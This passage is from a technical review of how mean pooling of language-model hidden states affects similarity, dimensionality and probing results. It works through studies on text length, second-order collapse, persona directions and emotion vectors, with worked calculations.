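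Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, studied the cosine similarity between mean-pooled vectors. In their model, each token is a shared mean vector μ plus independent noise of equal size in every direction. For two texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine similarity is approximately

1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)),

where ρ is the average squared length of a token's noise divided by the squared length of μ. In their simulation ρ is about 41, so two texts of 100 tokens have a similarity of 0.71 and two texts of 1,000 tokens have 0.96, although the texts contain nothing but noise.

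The effect of length was large in trained models too. Across 164 programming problems with solutions in four languages, the ratio of the programs' lengths alone explained 52 to 75 percent of the variance in how close the Python solution was to the others in the middle layers of four code models. For translated sentence pairs in Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23 percent of the variance in similarity between English and French and 33 percent between English and German.

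But this model does not predict a low PR. The averages are centred on μ for texts of every length, and those of short texts only scatter more widely around it. Since the scatter is equal in all directions, the PR after subtracting the mean equals the number of coordinates for any mixture of lengths. Length can therefore strongly affect cosine similarity without affecting dimensionality.

The model also does not fully explain Mitra and Kumar's results. They argue that Python seemed closest to the other languages because its programs are the shortest, but their formula gives shorter texts a lower similarity to everything. The model does fit their finding that the score rose as the programs' lengths became more equal. A centre that moves with length would also fit this finding, because texts of equal length would then share the same offset.

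Liu and Shu provide better evidence that the centre moves. They took 20,000 long comments, cut each to its first k words, and measured the average cosine similarity among the shortened comments. With DeBERTa it rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. This alone could be the effect that Mitra and Kumar describe. Liu and Shu then subtracted the mean of the whole corpus, scaled the vectors back to length 1 and measured again:

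| Words kept | Average cosine similarity after subtracting the corpus mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.337 |
| 40 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.321 |

These averages are nearly the squared length of each group's mean vector, so all three would be close to zero if text length changed only the scatter of the vectors. But the vectors of ten-word comments share an offset from the corpus mean that makes up about a third of their squared length, and those of 150-word comments share an offset of about the same proportion. Forty-word comments share almost no offset, and the median comment in the corpus has between 28 and 47 words. Short and long texts therefore occupy separate regions away from the centre, like the texts of 50 and 200 tokens in the example.

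A second result is that the signal lies among the strongest directions. Liu and Shu split the average similarity into contributions from each principal direction and tracked them over 84 months. After centring, the first direction contributed 56 percent and the next four another 29 percent. The monthly contributions of the first direction and of the next four both had correlations above 0.8 with average log length. These are monthly averages, so the correlations for individual comments may be much weaker.

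How much this lowers DeBERTa's PR is unknown. If length accounted for the entire first direction, removing it could raise the PR from at most 9 to at most about 36. But length may account for only part of that direction. A comment cut to ten words keeps its opening but loses its argument, and that difference in content could also give short texts an offset. Content could affect long texts too, because 150 words usually have more varied content than ten, and Gao, Xu and colleagues found with joined sentences that mixed content draws text vectors together more than length does.

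The cause of the moving centre is also unknown. A massive activation would produce it, as would any marker that appears once per text, because its weight in the average is 1/n. Hidden states that change gradually from the start of a text to its end would also produce it, and Lubana, Rager and colleagues observed such a change in two language models. Liu and Shu did not test which of these applies to DeBERTa.

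The length effect is large enough that it can mislead studies that compare groups of texts over time. Liu had concluded from DeBERTa vectors that conservative Reddit users' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to those of liberal users. Liu and Shu later replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any user and any month, and this reproduced 81 percent of the apparent difference between the groups. Conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. In the earlier study, Liu had mistaken the end of that decline for a change in what people wrote.

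Some other encoders are less sensitive to length. With all-mpnet-base, the average similarity of the shortened comments stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length, with no steady trend. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, Mitra and Kumar found that length explained less than 1 percent of the variance in similarity with mean pooling, but 21 percent with the final token. With BGE-base, however, average similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, even though the model was trained for sentence similarity.

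Arda and Yener represented news articles by their classification tokens and divided the articles into four length bands, from 71 to 3,419 tokens. The largest covariance eigenvalues were nearly identical in all four bands. This doesn't establish that length has no effect, because computing a separate covariance matrix for each band subtracts that band's own mean. The four spectra would still match if the bands had different means, and the difference would appear only in a covariance matrix for all the articles together.

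## What does a mean-pooled vector lose, and what does it keep?

Pooled vectors can have a low participation ratio (PR) without having lost information about their texts. A direction with very little variance hardly affects the PR, but a probe can still use it if the noise along it is even smaller.

### Variance and information

Suppose pooled vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates. The first has variance 100 and nothing to do with the subject of the text. The second is +0.1 for texts about law and −0.1 for the others, with half the texts in each group, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its variance is 0.1² + 0.02² = 0.0104. Then

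PR = (100 + 0.0104)² / (100² + 0.0104²) ≈ 1.0002

error rate of a cut at zero = P(noise above 5 standard deviations) ≈ 0.0000003.

The vectors are one-dimensional as measured by the PR, but a classifier that uses the second coordinate is wrong only about three times in ten million. Deleting that coordinate would lower the PR by just 0.0002 and reduce the classifier to guessing. A high PR doesn't guarantee that vectors are informative either. Vectors of 768 independent noise values with equal variance have a PR of 768 but contain no information about any text.

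Some probes would miss the second coordinate. Turning an input of 0.1 into an output of 1 takes a weight of 10, and ridge regression penalizes large weights. Under a strong penalty, chance correlations with the first coordinate can outweigh the real signal in the second. When a regularized probe fails on pooled vectors, the vectors may still contain the information in a direction that the penalty suppressed.

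Something similar happens in real pooled vectors. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, looked for the step at which an AI agent's failed attempt first went wrong. They represented each step by the average of its tokens' hidden states, computed the strongest directions in a collection of these averages, and scored each step by how weakly its average projected onto a chosen group of directions. In one set of 126 failed runs with about nine steps each, scoring with the strongest directions identified the correct step 12.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than scoring with random directions (13.2 percent). Scoring with a group of the same size that left out the strongest direction identified it 39.2 percent of the time.

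They did not subtract the mean first, so the strongest direction probably lies close to the average step. They also needed labelled runs to choose the group, and could not have identified it from the spectrum alone. In a second set of runs, the best group began with the strongest direction, so variance was a good guide to usefulness there, though it had been a poor one in the first set.

### Order and spread

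If every word had one fixed vector, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have identical averages. In a transformer, a word's position and context change its hidden state before pooling, so the two sentences generally have different averages. Mean pooling discards the order of the hidden states, but the average can still contain information that the model computed from word order.

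Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B captions of images, asked it to imagine each scene, and averaged the hidden states of the 128 tokens it generated. They then measured whether captions with similar averages belonged to similar images, as judged by a separate vision model. When they shuffled the generated words and ran the model on the shuffled text, agreement with the images fell but stayed above chance. This suggests that the original average partly reflected word order, but that much of its content did not depend on order.

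Averaging also discards the spread of tokens around their mean. If praise is positive and criticism negative along some direction, a review with one token at +1 and another at −1 has the same average as a review with both tokens at 0, although the first is mixed and the second is neutral. That coordinate of the average can't distinguish the two reviews, but another direction might if the model has already computed that opinions in the first are divided.

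A pooled vector with 768 coordinates of 16 bits each can hold 12,288 bits, far more than the 1,560 or so needed to specify 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But this capacity is only an upper limit on what an average could contain. Training a decoder to reconstruct the text from the pooled vector is a demanding test of what it does contain. Exact reconstruction would show that word order and rare words had survived, but failure might only mean that the decoder was too weak.

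### Measuring second-order collapse

To measure second-order collapse, in which differently shaped token clouds have nearly the same average, Hara and colleagues give each pair of texts the score

(1 − d_μ) · d_Σ.

Before computing it, they divide each text's hidden states by the length of the text's average, so that every pooled vector has length 1.

- d_μ is the distance between the two pooled vectors, ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/4. It equals (1 − cosine similarity)/2, so it is 0 for identical vectors, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite ones.
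- d_Σ is the distance between the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ of the two texts' tokens, each taken around its own text's mean. The formula is [tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ − 2 tr((Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)]/4. If both clouds have the same principal directions, this is a quarter of the sum of squared differences between their standard deviations.
- The factor 1 − d_μ discounts differences in spread when the averages already separate the texts.

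The score runs from 0 to 1 as long as neither text's total variance exceeds 2. The sum d_μ + d_Σ is a quarter of the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian clouds, a standard measure of how far points must move to turn one cloud into the other. The score depends only on the clouds' means and covariances.

For example, if two texts have d_Σ = 0.4 and their pooled vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, then d_μ is 0.05 and the score is 0.38. If the pooled vectors are instead at right angles, the score is still 0.2.

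Hara and colleagues sampled 1,000 Wikipedia texts and computed the score for all 499,500 pairs. They compared four pretrained models with eight encoders made from them by contrastive fine-tuning, which trains a model to place related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart.

| Pretrained model | Average score | Encoders made from it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
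| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base-v2 0.100 |
| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 0.122 |

Fine-tuning lowered the score in seven of eight cases, though by only 0.017 in two of them. In all-MiniLM-L12-v2, it raised the score from 0.242 to 0.313. Contrastive training therefore doesn't guarantee less collapse. The very low scores come from the E5 and GTE encoder families.

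The formula also shows that most of GTE-base's improvement over BERT must come from smaller differences in spread, unless many pairs of texts point in opposing directions. For pooled vectors with a cosine similarity of zero or more, 1 − d_μ is at least 0.5, so moving the averages further apart can at most halve the score. This means d_Σ is at most twice the score, which puts GTE-base's average d_Σ at no more than about 0.036. BERT's average d_Σ must be at least 0.396, because the score can never exceed d_Σ.

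### Why the score falls

The differences in spread are small in GTE-base because the tokens of each text lie close to their mean. Hara and colleagues traced this through the layers of BERT and GTE-base, and by their measure, attention draws a text's tokens together in every layer of both. The residual connection then adds back each token's earlier state, including its differences from the other tokens. In the last layer, these differences are close to zero relative to the length of the mean vector in GTE-base, but larger in BERT.

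A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which tokens concentrate like this, for a simplified layer with a single attention head and independent random inputs. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning produces those conditions, and Hara and colleagues leave that question open. One suggestion is that contrastive training computes its loss only from the averaged vector, so it favors token states that all carry the information needed in the average.

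Concentration makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of what a pooled vector keeps. If a model gave every token of every text the same vector, both distances would be zero, and so would the score. Pooling would lose nothing, because the model would already have removed all the information. A low score means that averaging discards little of the difference between two texts' hidden states, but not that those states still contain much information about the texts.

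The d_Σ term also depends heavily on how far the tokens spread, and less on the shape of the spread than its definition suggests. Suppose two texts of 25 tokens each have hidden states drawn from the same round distribution in 768 dimensions. Each text's tokens vary along only 24 directions, and two random sets of 24 directions hardly overlap in 768 dimensions. By a rough calculation, d_Σ would be about 85 percent of the maximum for that amount of variance. Real hidden states share some strong directions, which would lower the figure, but in short texts part of d_Σ is still sampling noise.

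The comparison with benchmark results fits this reading. Across the 12 models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.678 with performance on MTEB, a collection of 41 tasks for text embeddings. A simpler measure, the tokens' average squared distance from their mean divided by the squared length of that mean, correlated at −0.622. The full score's correlation is slightly stronger, perhaps because the score also depends on how far apart different texts are, but with 12 models the difference could easily be chance. Fine-tuning is also an obvious common cause, since it improves benchmark performance and usually concentrates the tokens, so the correlation is weak evidence that avoiding collapse makes an encoder more useful.

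The score compares texts in pairs and doesn't measure the PR. If every token's vector equaled its text's mean, every pair would score 0, whether the means of different texts varied along one direction or hundreds.

### Which features dominate the average

*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* found that a few dictionary directions dominate the average of a sentence's tokens. It also measured which kinds of words those directions respond to, using about 20,000 sentences from the Brown corpus of American English texts and a dictionary of 64 directions for a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Training encouraged the directions to predict each word's part of speech and grammatical role.

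Averaging is linear, so the pooled vector s is the sum of the dictionary directions d_k, each multiplied by its average activation z̄_k over the sentence. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* defines the contribution of a direction as

a_k = z̄_k ⟨d_k, s⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. These contributions add up to the squared length of the pooled vector. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, and punctuation far less. Among grammatical roles, the root of the sentence (usually its main verb), subjects and objects dominated.

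A feature can make a small contribution and still be recoverable. If the directions are at right angles and have length 1, a_k is z̄_k². In a sentence of 20 tokens, a noun direction with activation 1 on five tokens has an average activation of 0.25 and contributes 0.0625. A numeral direction with activation 1 on a single token averages 0.05 and contributes 0.0025, or 1/25 as much. A probe could still detect the numeral from the average if little else varied along its direction, but it could not distinguish one token with activation 1 from two with activation 0.5.

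The paper's ranking of word types therefore describes what makes up the average, not what a reader could recover from it. The ranking also comes from one small model, and its labels are somewhat loose. One direction with little influence is called an adjective detector at first and an adverb detector later.

### Spread-out and concentrated signals

Whether averaging helps a task depends largely on how many tokens carry the relevant signal. Suppose we want to tell apart two equally common kinds of text, each 100 tokens long. Along one direction, every token has independent noise with standard deviation 1, and texts of one kind have an additional signal. The table shows the accuracy of the best single threshold:

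| Signal | A fixed token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 added to all 100 tokens | 60% | 99% | 73% |
| 5 added to one token in an unknown place | about 50% | 60% | 96% |
| 5 added to the final token only | 99% if we read the final token | 60% | 96% |

Averaging over 100 tokens with independent noise reduces the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. A signal of 0.5 in every token is unchanged, so it is five times the remaining noise. A signal of 5 in one token shrinks to 0.05, which is half the remaining noise. Taking the maximum instead keeps the large value, but it also picks up the largest noise value, which is typically about 2.5 among 100 tokens.

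More generally, if k of n tokens carry a signal of equal strength, the mean separates the texts better than a single signal-bearing token only when k is larger than √n, which for 100 tokens means more than ten. When tokens are correlated, averaging cancels less of the noise, as in the calculation of the effective number of tokens, so more of them must carry the signal.

### Tasks in which averaging helps

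Tasks about a text as a whole mostly fit the first row of the table. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) compared pooling rules on several pretrained models. With Llama3-8B, mean pooling classified 87.6 percent of customers' banking questions correctly and last-token pooling 45.1 percent. On a test of sentence similarity, the correlation with human ratings was 0.624 for the mean and 0.017 for the last token. But with Mistral-7B, the two rules were practically equal on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations.

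Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also found that averaging helped locate the faulty step in an agent's run. On the set of 126 runs, their basic score found the right step 39.15 percent of the time with mean pooling and 29.10 percent with last-token pooling. This result is less secure than it looks because it comes from three random splits with 63 test runs each. The gap amounts to 19 of 189 predictions, and the same run can appear in more than one split. A second language model gave almost the same gap, but on another set of runs the first model scored 21.01 percent with both pooling methods. The final token of a step may mostly reflect what comes next, as the paper suggests, while evidence of an error is spread over the step.

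In the image-caption experiment, the mean of the generated tokens scored 0.411 for agreement with the vision model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and unrelated representations score about 0. Max pooling scored 0.351, and the best single token scored 0.291. Averages over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the end of the prompt.

The difference between prompt and generated tokens may come from how attention works in Qwen3-14B. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a token early in the prompt can't carry information about the rest of the caption, and including it dilutes the average. Every generated token comes after the whole caption and can carry information about all of it.

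Whether averaging helps for prompts depends somewhat on the measure. Wang and colleagues also used each caption's vector to rank the other captions, and noted the position of the first one with a closely similar image. The median position was 7 for averages over generated tokens, 12 for averages over the caption, 19 for the caption's last token and 39 for the last generated token. Averaging over the caption therefore helped on this test, but in a clustering test the caption's last token did slightly better than the average.

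Wang and colleagues argue that generated tokens carry complementary information and that averaging does more than reduce noise. They show that adding random noise to the average lowers its agreement with the images, and that agreement disappears when they pair captions with the wrong images. These tests rule out the possibility that averaging any set of vectors would raise agreement. They don't rule out the possibility that averaging only reduces noise around a signal that all the tokens share. Such noise reduction could also explain why combining three separate generations from the same prompt improved agreement. Captions of different regions of one image provide better evidence for complementary information, because combining the vectors for three regions worked better than using any one of them.

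Averaging more tokens can also reduce agreement with the images. When Qwen3-14B processed text generated by another model, OLMo3-7B, agreement rose at first and then declined as more tokens were averaged. In one example, OLMo3 placed a Dublin power station in Ontario. Wang and colleagues suspect that such errors conflict with what Qwen3 represents about the scene, though they did not test this separately.

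This also bears on second-order collapse. If a text's token vectors lie close to their mean, replacing them with the mean loses little information. But this closeness cannot explain why the mean of the generated tokens works better than any one of them. The tokens have to differ in ways that let averaging cancel noise or add information.

### Tasks in which averaging hurts

Next-token prediction is close to the case in the last row of the table. Ennadir and colleagues tested it on short stories, counting a prediction as correct if the true token was among the model's ten most likely. With Llama3-8B, last-token pooling reached 90.6 percent accuracy and mean pooling reached 56.0 percent. The gap was larger with GPT-2, where last-token pooling reached 84.6 percent and mean pooling 38.8 percent. This is expected because pretraining adjusts each token's hidden state to predict the token after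 it. Averaging mixes the last token's state, which the task needs, with states that predict earlier tokens.

Ennadir and colleagues also learned the weight of each position in the average during training. With Mistral-7B, the weights became nearly equal for text classification but concentrated on the final token for next-token prediction. Because the model and the form of the pooling rule were the same in both cases, this is good evidence that the signals useful for the two tasks are distributed differently across positions.

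Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They derive upper bounds on how much a small change in the input can change the pooled vector. For n tokens, the bound contains a factor of 1/√n for the mean, 1 for the last token and √n for the sum of the hidden states. They conclude that the mean suits tasks about the whole text, while pooling methods with larger factors suit tasks that depend on local detail.

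But for texts of equal length, the sum is the mean multiplied by n, so the two contain the same information, and a classifier can undo the difference by rescaling its weights. The limits therefore describe how sensitive a vector is to small changes, not how much information it keeps. In the experiments, the sum predicted the next token less accurately than the mean in all five models tested, although its factor is larger.

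Detecting false statements is closer to the middle row, because an error may affect only a few tokens and its position is unknown. Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained classifiers to detect false answers from a language model's hidden states in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*. A small network first turned each token's hidden state into 256 learned features. The classifier then used either the mean or the maximum of each feature across the answer's tokens.

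The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that a false answer gets a higher score than a true one. The maximum did better than the mean in all 12 combinations of three language models and four sets of questions, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points depending on the model. With TriviaQA questions and Llama-3.3-70B, for example, the AUC was 0.937 for the maximum and 0.911 for the mean. The mean still worked well, so averaging evidently kept much of the signal.

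The advantage depended on learning the features first. Fujikawa and Sato found that taking the maximum of the raw hidden-state coordinates did worse than taking the mean in nine of the 12 cases. A raw coordinate usually mixes several features, so taking maxima from different tokens may combine values that never occurred together. With the mean, pooling before rather than after feature extraction changed the AUC by at most 0.2 points, so extracting features token by token helped little unless it was combined with the maximum.

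They also argue theoretically that mean pooling dilutes the training signal. If a feature is active in only s of T tokens, the mean passes on a weaker signal than the maximum does. Under their assumptions, the squared size of the signal differs by a factor that grows as (T/s)². For two active tokens in a hundred, that factor is 2,500, up to a constant. The argument assumes that the feature is exactly zero in all other tokens, and the case for the maximum would be weaker with noisy features.

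The evidence is mixed on whether longer answers dilute a local error more, as one would expect them to. Fujikawa and Sato compared answers limited to 256 and 1,024 tokens. With Mistral-Nemo, the advantage of the maximum over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 1.3 points at the shorter limit and 1.0 at the longer one. Llama's answers only about doubled in average length, from 188 to 391 tokens, while Mistral's nearly quadrupled. But the prompts and the share of false answers also changed between the two settings, and Mistral-Nemo's training set at the longer limit contained only 69 false answers, so its larger advantage there may not be due to length.

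## What does this change in claims about how models represent things?

Researchers have also used pooled vectors as evidence that middle layers expand or compress their input, that personas and emotions occupy a few directions, and that two models or languages represent something in the same way. Averaging affects the evidence for some of these claims much more than for others.

### Dimensionality from layer to layer

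*Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, 2023) measured the intrinsic dimension of final-token hidden states, one per text, in three OPT models. These states have 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates, depending on the model, but their intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 and hardly changed across layers for most datasets. The results therefore show little of the rise and fall in intrinsic dimension that can be read as a model building a rich description of its input and then compressing it.

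Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a clear peak in dimension across layers. They used the final tokens of 20-token passages in five language models with 32 layers each. In four of the models, the dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak in dimension was much weaker when they shuffled the words of the corpus, and untrained models had no peak. Passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models they checked.

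Averaging over tokens cannot have created this peak, because nobody averaged. Valeriani and colleagues did average, over the amino acids of a protein or the pixels of an image, and they found an early peak too:

| Models | Vector for each input | Estimator | Highest dimension | Shape across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, three sizes | Final token | Expected simplex skewness, among others | On the order of 10 | Mostly flat |
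| Five language models | Final token | GRIDE | On the order of 10 | Early or middle peak, usually a weaker late one |
| ESM-2, proteins | Mean | TwoNN | About 20 to 32 | Early peak, then a plateau at 5 to 7 |
| Image GPT, images | Mean | TwoNN | About 25 to 32 | Early peak, then a minimum near 22 |

A peak appears under both pooling rules, which is decent evidence that it doesn't depend on which rule is used. The evidence would be stronger if both rules had been tested on the same kinds of input. The averaged results come from proteins and images. Valeriani and colleagues also tested one language model, but Cheng and colleagues describe that test as a preliminary analysis on a single dataset.

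Choices other than the pooling rule also matter. Both language studies include OPT-6.7B and use the final token, but the model's profile is mostly flat in one and has a peak in the other. The 2023 study used a different estimator for its main results and took its vectors after normalization. The 2024 study chose a neighbourhood size for each model, corpus and layer by finding a range where the estimate was stable. Any of these differences, or the choice of texts, could explain why the profiles differ.

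The height of the peak is much less certain than its existence, because height can depend on how many tokens go into each average. The table therefore doesn't show that proteins have a richer representation than sentences. Even with the pooling rule fixed, Cheng and colleagues found that height was less closely related to prediction error than position was. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, models that predicted text better tended to have higher peaks, but the rank correlation between prediction error and height was only −0.46 (p = 0.09), compared with a correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01) between prediction error and the layer where the peak began. The 15 points come from just five models, so even the second result needs replication.

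The two groups disagree about where in the network meaning appears. Valeriani and colleagues found that a pooled vector's neighbours came to share its class as the dimension fell, and they recommend the layers where the dimension reaches its minimum after the first peak. In the 2024 language study, probes for grammar and meaning came close to their best accuracy during the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that averaging and the type of probe may partly explain the difference.

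This is plausible because a vector's nearest neighbours depend on every direction with a lot of variance, so a neighbour-based probe improves when irrelevant variation shrinks. A trained probe can give irrelevant directions little weight. The same layers could therefore score poorly with a neighbour-based probe and well with a trained one. This comparison contradicts the general claim that meaning emerges through compression, although the claim may still hold for pooled protein and image vectors.

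### The valley inside a text

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite pattern, a valley in the middle layers of Pythia. It defines two measures based on the entropy of eigenvalue shares. Prompt entropy uses the token vectors of a single text. Dataset entropy uses one vector per text, the mean of that text's token vectors.

The valley is in prompt entropy, which describes the tokens within one text, so it is not evidence for or against the peak in differences between texts.

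Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues later traced such valleys to the enormous activation of the first token. Skean and colleagues had attributed the valley to next-token training, which they think makes the middle layers filter out detail, but one of their measurements fits the later explanation well. They computed entropy at several points within each layer and found that it dropped only mildly in the raw outputs of attention and the feed-forward network. It dropped markedly after the residual connections, which carry the first token's huge values from layer to layer.

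Skean and colleagues also state a theorem that connects the two measures. Under certain conditions on the data, dataset entropy grows faster when the tokens within each text are diverse than when they are nearly alike. The theorem is not a general rule for estimating one measure from the other. In the earlier worked example, the tokens within each text were as diverse as possible, yet averages of 100 tokens had a participation ratio (PR) of only 6.0.

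### Personas as a few directions

Some of the most prominent claims about low-dimensional representation concern the character a chatbot plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a "persona space" in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The method has four steps:

1. Prompt the model to play each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Five system prompts and 240 questions give 1,200 answers per role.
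2. Have another language model judge whether each answer plays the role, and drop those that don't.
3. Average the middle-layer hidden states over the tokens of the remaining answers. A role can give two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play.
4. Subtract the mean of all the role vectors and compute their principal components.

This produced 377 to 463 vectors per model, and it took only 4 to 19 components to capture 70 percent of their variance. If k directions hold at least 70 percent of the variance, the PR cannot exceed k/0.7², so it is at most about 8 for the model that needed four components and about 39 for the one that needed 19. Even 377 vectors could have spread over 376 directions, so the number of vectors does not explain such low values.

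Each role vector is an average over tokens, questions and system prompts. Suppose the variance among answers within one role is 30 times the variance between the roles' underlying means. Averaging 1,200 independent answers would reduce it to 30/1,200, or 2.5 percent, of the variance between roles. Using the same questions for every role reduces it further, because subtracting the overall mean removes whatever a question adds equally to all roles.

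Filtering partly undoes this advantage. Lu and colleagues kept roles with as few as ten suitable answers. For such a role, the leftover variation in the same example is 30/10, or three times the variance between roles, and the topics of the ten questions no longer match those of the other roles. This variation usually spreads over many directions and raises the count, so it is unlikely to explain why the count is so low, though it could account for some of the weaker components.

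Averaging is reasonable here because a persona is supposed to stay the same as the model answers questions about different subjects, so variation from one word or question to the next is a nuisance. To find out how a consultant persona differs from a ghost persona, it is sensible to compare their mean activations over many answers. Averaging also gives a result that other researchers can reproduce with new questions.

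The result describes how role averages differ. It does not show that the model computes in a space of 4 to 19 dimensions whenever it plays a role. Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space explained between 19.4 and 33.6 percent of the activation variance, depending on the model, across 18,777 replies from a collection of ordinary chats. They expect the rest to reflect the content and syntax of the reply. A model needs that information to predict the next word, whatever character it is playing.

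The count also depends on which roles are in the sample. Lu and colleagues take the low dimensionality as a sign that they captured the important components, though they acknowledge that their list of roles is probably incomplete. This inference is weak, because a narrow list would also give a low count. They have better evidence from repeating the analysis with 240 character traits, such as "methodical" and "flippant", which again gave a low-dimensional space with a similar first component.

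### What survives of the Assistant Axis

The evidence for the first principal component is stronger than the evidence for the number of components. In all three models, this component separates fantastical characters from roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between models. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant is 0.03 from one end on the first component but at least 0.27 from either end on each of the next nine.

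Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis separately, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the mean of the fully played roles. The axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in the middle layer of each model. They added this direction to the hidden states at every token position during text generation. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities, and stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Limiting how far the hidden states could move along the axis reduced harmful answers.

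This intervention changes individual token states, so it is evidence that the direction affects the model's computation, even though averaging was needed to find it. But steering along one direction doesn't show how many other directions a persona uses. The claim that there is an influential assistant-like direction is therefore still well supported, while the claim that personas are low-dimensional holds only for their averages.

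Lu and colleagues also found nearly identical components in Gemma's base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, and they suggest that the axes come from pretraining. This result is weaker than it looks because the base model processed the trained model's answers instead of writing its own, so both sets of role vectors came from the same text. Some of the agreement could come from differences in vocabulary between a ghost's answers and a consultant's, which any language model would pick up.

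### Emotions and the words that go with them

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested this vocabulary explanation for emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's hidden states from the 50th token of each story onwards, then averaged across the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. They also removed the strongest directions found in emotionally neutral text, enough to account for half of that text's variance.

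The first principal component of the 171 vectors ordered emotions from unpleasant to pleasant, and the second roughly followed arousal, or intensity. These are the two main dimensions in many psychological accounts of human emotion. The model's emotion space has more than two effective dimensions, though, because these components held 26 and 15 percent of the variance, leaving 59 percent for the others. These shares put the PR between about 6 and 11, which is still low for 171 vectors.

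Sofroniew and colleagues call the geometry unsurprising and treat it as a check that their vectors make sense. They expect that a simple embedding model would show something similar, and Barenholtz (2026) provides evidence for this in *World Properties without World Models*. He replaced a language model's activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. To get a vector for a story, he averaged its words' vectors, ignoring their order.

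Since the original stories were not public, Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same prompt. The prompt forbade naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. On topics held out from training, the averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Classification among the 12 emotions was correct for 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with 8.3 percent for random guessing. Directions made only from the static vectors of the emotion words still reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

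So a story about grief has a recognizable average even without a network to process it, because grief has its own vocabulary. Barenholtz did not estimate the dimensionality of these averages, and he used different stories, so his results don't prove that the geometry in Claude comes from vocabulary. But they do show that separating emotions in averaged activations is not enough to establish that a model has an abstract concept of each one.

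The choice of stories also affects the second component. *Where Do Models Find Happiness? (2026)* extracted emotion vectors from Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using one set of stories written by each model family. The second component's correlation with human arousal ratings was at most 0.21 in either model with the Apertus stories, and at least 0.43 in both with the Gemma stories. The original study had found 0.66 in Claude. Because the Gemma stories gave higher correlations in both models, the difference probably comes from the corpus. Averaging over a corpus removes variation within it but not the peculiarities of the corpus as a whole.

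A very small set of averages can look low-dimensional simply because it contains so few vectors. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) ran the analysis on six emotion vectors at a time. Two components captured more than half the variance in all 30 sets and at least 60 percent in 25 of them. But six centred vectors span at most five directions, so two components would capture 40 percent even if the variance were spread equally. The first component's consistent match with pleasantness is more informative, with a median correlation of 0.90 across 21 sets from different models and sources. The match between the second component and arousal varied more.

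### A story's average is not a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for but did not find an emotional state that the model maintains throughout a story, although averaging over the whole story might suggest one. Their emotion vectors were most active where a character's emotion was expressed or could be inferred. In conversations, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was only weakly correlated with their activity just before the assistant's reply (r = 0.11). Activity just before the reply predicted the emotional tone of the answer better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

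Sofroniew and colleagues then trained a probe on dialogues in which a character's feelings sometimes differed from what the character was saying. The probe classified 15 emotions far better than chance, with 39 to 83 percent accuracy depending on the type of dialogue. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data. The model may instead look up a character's emotion through attention when it becomes relevant.

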